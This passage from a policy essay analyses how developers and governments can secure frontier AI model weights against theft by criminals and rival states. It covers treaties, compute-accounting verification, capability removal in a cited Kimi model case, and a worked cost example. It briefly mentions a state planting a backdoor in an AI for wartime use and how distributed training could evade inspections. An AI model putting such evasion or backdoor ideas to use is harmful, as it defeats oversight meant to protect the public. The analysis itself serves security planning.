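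The strategy has several weaknesses. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks it into separate claims and examines the grounds for each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question its starting premise, that winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely. They also count preventive war among the catastrophes that racing could cause, and concede only that "carefully crafted" deterrence might help.

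The trigger for an attack is also unclear. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI may speed up research gradually, and the two sides could disagree about when one has gone too far. Sabotage may also achieve little. If each successful attack delays a project by two months, a rival eight months behind needs four attacks to catch up. Once a developer has trained a model, bombing the data centre won't destroy backups stored elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres train a model together, which would give an attacker more sites to find and hit.

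Even perfect deterrence would not remove the risk of onward transfer, so SL3 may still be too weak to prevent misuse.

### Where rivals' interests overlap

If stolen weights help China catch up by five months, the United States loses five months of its lead. But terrorists who start a pandemic can kill people in both countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore predicts that rivals will cooperate against terrorists while continuing to threaten each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

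Amodei puts competition with China first, but he also thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest. His proposal for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models depends on this cooperation. Testing would have to be global, because a dangerous model published in one country is available everywhere.

Rival states have a weaker shared interest in preventing cyberattacks. A government may tolerate criminals who attack only its rival's companies, and it may want the same hacking abilities for itself. Few governments would be as tolerant of a contagious disease, since it could spread to their own people.

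Rivals could also help each other with some kinds of weight security. Sharing advice on screening employees, limiting access and stopping criminal gangs would make both countries' models harder for terrorists to steal, and would hinder their own spies very little. But a state that shared methods for reaching SL5 would be helping to keep its own intelligence service out of its rival's systems. Cooperation on security will therefore probably be easiest around SL3.

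### Treaties also need secure weights

Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that let the agency check their rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. This is more practical than it may sound because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers in the world, while each of the controlled dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59.

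*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would stop countries from building superintelligence until they can do it safely. It openly accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. A government that wants a lead mainly to gain time might accept the treaty, since it would provide more time if it worked, but a government that values the lead above everything else would reject it.

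Inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a large model. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, compute accounting, which works like an audit of chip time. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, a common regulatory threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 8.8 million are far too few for such a run. But eight such data centres would have about 70 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough if they can train one model together.

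Theft could undo all this, because a state that has promised not to train a stronger model could steal one instead and run it where no inspector will look. Scher and Thiergart say that checking how countries use AI may require strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, and then close monitoring of that data centre. They list protection against weight theft among the measures that governments need to start on early.

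Some of the equipment that protects weights could also help verify how chips are being used. RAND's SL4 uses a low-bandwidth connection to stop weights from leaving. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar limit to show that a group of chips isn't taking part in a larger training run, since answering users in text needs much less bandwidth than training.

Inspections also create a risk, because an inspector could be a spy. Confidential computing might let a foreign government test a model without seeing its weights, but Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They thought countries could soon verify many agreements by relying on physical access, but that most less intrusive methods needed years of development.

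### Would a shared regime make protection unnecessary?

Anthropic says that actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A state that steals a model adds much less danger if it has to test the model, restrict its use and guard it as well as the original developer did.

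It makes less sense for lead denial. The rival would still catch up, and could use the model to strengthen its army or watch its citizens unless the regime also restricted those uses. The July post by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats those uses as the greatest danger. Anthropic's policy is compatible with the post but addresses a different goal, so a regime that satisfied the policy might do nothing to achieve the post's goal.

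"Credible" is also a demanding condition. A member that broke into another member's servers would give good evidence that it didn't intend to follow the rules. Each member would need to trust the others' security, since criminals can steal from whichever member has the weakest security. If the United States and China joined and Russia did not, developers would still face one of the world's best intelligence services, so the exemption might not lower the security level they need.

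A treaty regime can also collapse, and a state that copied the weights while it was a member would keep them. If the chance of collapse were 10% a year, the chance over five years would be about 41%. RAND estimates that defences against top intelligence services take about five years to build, so a developer that stopped work on them when a treaty began could not expect to have them ready when the treaty collapsed.

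## What should developers and governments do with a model that raises both concerns?

A developer can start from a simple rule: protect the weights at the highest security level that either goal demands, and lower the level only when that goal's protection period ends. If M(t) is the level that preventing misuse demands at time t, and D(t) is the level that lead denial demands, the model needs:

S(t) = the higher of M(t) and D(t)

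Suppose denying rival states a lead requires SL5 for six months, and preventing misuse requires SL3 for two years. The developer then needs SL5 for the first six months and SL3 for the remaining 18 months. It doesn't need two separate defences, because each RAND level builds on the one below.

M(t) can be higher than SL3. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, well-funded groups and leaks from states may raise it to SL4. If the developer also fears that a hostile state would use the model as a weapon, that threat adds a third level, and the rule is to use the highest of the three.

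### Objections to the rule

The rule can require a security level that nobody can reach. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks SL5 isn't currently possible. An impossible requirement can also discourage honest testing. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

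These are good reasons to have someone without a stake in the result do the testing, and to plan for falling short of the required level, but they don't justify calling a lower level adequate. If a model needs SL5 protection and has only SL4, the developer should say so and choose a fallback.

Strong security can also slow the leading developer. Suppose it slows research by 10%, so the developer loses 1.2 months of progress over a year. If a theft would save the rival five months, and the security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%, it preserves two months of lead on average, for a net gain of 0.8 months. If the slowdown were 20%, the developer would lose 2.4 months to preserve two. A government that cared only about the lead would then be right to accept weaker security, though the stronger security might still be worth having to prevent misuse.

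Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both suggest having the tools for SL5 ready, so that developers can work at full speed until a model needs the protection.

Spending on defences against states may also do less good than fixing ordinary weaknesses. In the earlier example, non-state groups had a 1% chance a year of stealing the weights directly and a 1% chance of getting them through a state. If $200 million spent on staff screening and supplier security cuts the chance of direct theft to 0.3%, the total risk of these groups getting the weights falls by 0.7 percentage points. If the same money spent on shielded rooms cuts the chance of theft by states from 20% to 18%, that total falls by only 0.1 points.

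A developer should finish SL3 before it buys the more exotic parts of SL5, but it should not wait to start on chips and buildings, which take years to prepare. Some measures serve both goals from the start, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them.

### Choices when the required level is out of reach

| Choice | Effect on misuse | Effect on a rival state | Main drawback |
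|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Leaves nothing to steal yet | Leaves nothing to steal yet | Others may catch up |
| Delay release | Stops misuse by customers | Stops paid use and distillation | Thieves can still take the weights |
| Restrict internal use | Fewer people can leak the weights | Fewer people for spies to target | Slower research |
| Use fewer, better protected sites | Fewer copies to steal | Fewer places to attack | Less computing power |
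| Remove a dangerous capability | Makes a stolen copy less useful | Little, unless the state wants that capability | Removal may be incomplete |
| Release a weaker version | Limits what customers can do | Limits what a rival can distil | The strong version still needs guarding |
| Proceed and disclose the risk | None directly | None directly | Works only if someone acts on the warning |

Only a delay in training ensures that there are no weights to steal. Delaying release is often easier, but a finished model stored on a server is as easy to steal as one that customers can already use. A delay works best when it has a clear end, such as the opening of a secure site in three months. If SL5 security becomes available in 2029, waiting for it would let a rival that is eight months behind move far ahead.

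A developer has to be physically able to pause or restrict its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company must commit firmly to keeping this ability, and worries that Anthropic no longer does. The timing may be tight because, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic is targeting July 2027 in its roadmap for broad security improvements but thinks automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027. Anthropic does expect to have met most of the roadmap's goals by then.

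Moving a model to a small, well-protected site, such as one of the pilot sites Nevo proposes, is a compromise between using the model freely and not training it. The developer would use the site's limited computing power for its most valuable projects and weaker models for the rest.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest version of "proceed and disclose". The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison is a major reason for proceeding, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

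Anthropic requires outside review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days.

GovAI welcomes the reports but doubts that admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect as pausing. A pause would show that the company took the danger seriously and might push others to act. Disclosure also doesn't prevent theft, so it is a poor substitute for security unless a government or another developer can respond to it.

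### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tested one of these fallbacks in public by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It did this because it planned to publish the weights, which makes a model available to everyone, as a public leak would.

Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier says the company traced the ability to security content in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

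The company then compared versions on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
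|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the full version's 57.2-point improvement over Kimi K3.

Moonshot said it didn't want an open-weight model to push the limits of what any AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) broadly supports this. On three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, the model did about as well as one Anthropic had released in June, four months earlier.

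How much a release adds to the risk of misuse, however, depends on what people could already download. DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's exploit test, so releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro may have added little for someone who wants help with a single flaw. But AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on longer attacks, so its release gave criminals something new, even after the removal.

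The comparison also produced a version that solves 90.5% of the tasks. Unless Moonshot deleted that version, someone could steal it. A company that removes an ability from its public model may therefore still have to guard a copy that has it. A developer can avoid this by removing the data before training any full-scale version, but then it can't measure the effect of the removal as directly. It could make the comparison on a smaller model instead.

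Removing dangerous capabilities might work better in biology than in hacking, because knowledge about pathogens overlaps less with everyday tasks than hacking does with programming. It would do little to deny rival states a lead. A rival that wants a model for AI research mostly wants its coding and reasoning abilities, and a developer can't remove those without ruining the product.

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find serious problems in a model, but defenders need much longer to fix the software it could attack.

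### Why one developer's security may achieve little

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The careful one has a 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, and the careless one has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 21.6%. Halving the careful developer's risk lowers that to 20.8%, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 11.8%.

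The next security improvement therefore does about 12 times as much good at the careless company as at the careful one. The difference is even larger if thieves look for the easiest target, since extra security at the careful company would only send them to the careless one. The careful company might do more good by sharing its security software with the careless one, or even paying to install it there.

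Security across the whole industry also has a limit when other companies publish their weights. In hacking, even perfect protection by every closed developer would buy defenders only the four to seven months measured in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

When one developer is clearly ahead, other developers' carelessness is a poor excuse for weak protection, because a thief can't steal a comparable model from any of them.

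### Can developers bind themselves?

A developer can promise a security level regardless of what its competitors do, promise it only if they do the same, or wait for a law that binds everyone.

GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy used to start with strong future protections, which the company could lower if competitors did less. The rewritten policy starts with weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The change in starting point matters when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic would then keep the weaker protections instead of the stronger ones.

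People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. GovAI found that the 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and that a later version widened the exception. In the discussion under Karnofsky's piece, one critic says Anthropic employees described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Another argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

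Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors don't apply in a close race against a careless one, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case.

Developers also can't easily tell what a competitor is doing, because companies keep the details of their security secret, partly to avoid helping thieves. Each may therefore lack the strong evidence that would trigger its promise. If two developers each promise to act once the other does, both can wait forever. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date and letting the same outside auditor inspect them both.

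Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. This could spread cheap improvements, such as better access-control tools, but it won't get any developer to SL5.

A law solves more of the problem than voluntary policies do. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary policies can't replace regulation and international cooperation. Anthropic itself says third parties should probably decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough. GovAI thinks that if Anthropic believes competition is the core problem, it should push harder for stronger rules.

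National laws don't bind foreign companies, and Karnofsky has warned that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. The limited reach of these laws matters more when the goal is to keep a dangerous model from terrorists, who could get a similar one from a careless developer abroad. If the goal is to keep American weights from China, the United States benefits from securing American companies whether or not Chinese companies secure theirs.

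### What should governments do for each goal?

| Measure | Value for preventing misuse | Value for lead denial |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intelligence | Moderate: warns of some criminal plots | High: reveals state operations a company can't see |
| Personnel vetting | High: finds some staff who might sell or leak weights | High: finds some planted agents |
| Funded secure sites | High only for the most dangerous models | High |
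| Binding standards | High: improve the weakest developers | High if they cover every domestic developer with a comparable model |
| Incident reporting | High: stops thieves from reusing a method | Moderate: companies often miss state intrusions |

Nevo wants intelligence agencies to issue regular and emergency reports on plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. The emergency reports would be more useful for deciding how to run a particular model, because a developer that learns a foreign intelligence service is targeting it could move the weights to a safer site that day.

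Nevo suggests that governments may have to create exceptions to employment law to allow vetting, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Employees also need a clear way to tell the authorities about threats or approaches from strangers. The few people who could undermine a system's security on their own might eventually need personal protection.

Nevo proposes that governments also map AI supply chains from factory to data centre and release some of their own technology for making hardware tamper-resistant. These measures would mainly help deny rival states a lead, since few terrorist groups could alter a chip in a factory.

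Binding standards should probably start by requiring SL3 of every developer whose model could help cause mass casualties. That would do more to prevent misuse than bringing one company to SL5. The standards could then require a higher level for the few models that top intelligence services would prioritize.

Developers should first report incidents to a confidential government office. If five developers use the same business software and a thief uses it to break into one of them, a warning within a day could protect the other four. An immediate public report would also alert other thieves to the weakness.

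### Who should pay, and who should decide?

Developers should pay for protection against criminals, terrorists and insiders because they create the danger and profit from the models. A binding standard prevents domestic competitors from gaining an advantage by not paying.

The case for public money is stronger when the protection mainly serves the country. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in a company's AI for use in a war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it. Suppose a secure site costs $2 billion and prevents expected losses of $500 million for the developer and $5 billion for the public. The developer won't build it alone. The government could require the site, contribute $1.5 billion, or own it and charge rent.

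A subsidy rewards companies for building dangerous models, so it should cover only security measures beyond those the binding standard requires. If developers rent space at a secure site, several can share it, but a breach there could expose more than one model.

Someone also has to decide when a model is strategically important. The developer sees the test results first, but it may avoid a finding that would bring delays and costs. Officials know more about foreign spies, but they may want the model for their own purposes. Mowshowitz asks who would judge a company's "strong argument" and also warns that government could use an arbitrary veto as leverage.

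It would be sensible for the developer to report early test results, a technical institute such as CAISI to check them, and the government to decide whether denying rival states a lead requires extra protection. The government should give its reasons and let the developer appeal. The decision should expire after about six months unless officials renew it, since most leads don't last much longer. Protections against misuse shouldn't depend on this decision, because a model can be dangerous in terrorists' hands without affecting the balance of power.

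### A worked decision

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer tests an early version of a model it plans to finish on March 1, 2027. The tests suggest that the finished model will help a small team of biologists overcome an obstacle that no downloadable model can help them overcome, and that it will double the speed of the developer's own research. All dates and numbers in this example are hypothetical.

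A rival state is eight months behind and would need two months to put a stolen copy to use, so lead denial matters until September 1, 2027. The developer expects a published model to match its model's biological ability by March 1, 2029. It judges that lead denial requires SL5, because the model would be a top target for spies, and that preventing misuse requires SL4.

| Period | Lead denial | Preventing misuse | Level under the rule |
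|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 to August 31, 2027 | SL5 | SL4 | SL5 |
| September 1, 2027 to February 28, 2029 | No extra demand | SL4 | SL4 |
| From March 1, 2029 | No extra demand | Depends on new tests | Set after testing |

The developer can't reach SL5 in time. Its main data centre is at SL3 and will reach SL4 on June 1. It also has a small SL4 site that can run the model but not train it.

In January the developer removes pathogen data from the remaining stages of training. In February it tests the model again with skilled biologists. The removal works better than Moonshot's did, and cuts the average harm from a leak to a non-state group from $200 billion to $40 billion. But the model still helps some teams get past the obstacle, so the developer keeps the SL4 requirement.

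It now has to decide what to do from March to May. It makes these estimates:

- **Research.** A month of extra progress is worth $500 million. Using the model everywhere would give three extra months, worth $1.5 billion. The small site would give 1.2, worth $600 million, because the most valuable projects would go first.
- **Theft by the rival state.** This would do $20 billion of harm on average, including the loss of lead. The chance over the three months is 15% at the main data centre and 1.5% at the small site.
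- **Leaks to non-state groups.** At the main data centre, the chance of direct theft is 0.5%, and 5% of state thefts lead to a leak. The total is 0.5% + (15% × 5%) = 1.25%. At the small site it is a tenth of that.

| Choice for March to May | Research benefit | Expected harm from state theft | Expected harm from leaks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model everywhere at SL3 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $500 million | −$2 billion |
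| Use it only at the small SL4 site | $600 million | $300 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Delay the end of training until June | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small site is the best choice. If the developer did not remove pathogen data, the expected harm from leaks there would be $250 million and the net benefit only $50 million, so small errors in the estimates could make a delay the better option. The table also leaves out the last weeks of training, when nearly finished checkpoints are in the main data centre, so the developer should tighten access there from January.

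On March 1 the developer moves the weights to the small site and deletes the copies in the main data centre. It tells the government that the model needs SL5 protection but has only SL4, and asks for warnings about foreign spies. If the small site fails a mock attack in February, the developer delays training instead.

On June 1 the main data centre reaches SL4. Suppose using the model everywhere now carries a 4% chance of state theft and a 0.3% chance of a leak over the next three months. The research benefit is $1.5 billion and the expected harm is $920 million, so the net benefit is $580 million, more than the small site offers. The developer expands its use of the model but keeps it off the market until September 1 so that the rival can't pay for access or distil it.

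From September, the rule requires only SL4 for this model, though its successor may need SL5. In March 2029, the developer compares the model's biological abilities with those of the best downloadable models before lowering the protection.

The developer might choose differently if it considered only its own interests. If it bore a tenth of the harm, it would gain a net $1.15 billion from using the model everywhere in March, compared with $565 million from using it at the small site. It would therefore use the model everywhere, at a net loss of $2 billion to everyone combined.

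A careless competitor would change the result again. Suppose another company already has an equal model at SL2, and every thief the first developer stops steals that one instead. The first developer would then give up $900 million of research benefit without preventing any harm. If the government required both companies to keep such models at SL4 sites, thieves would lose the easy target, and using only the small site would again be worth the cost.
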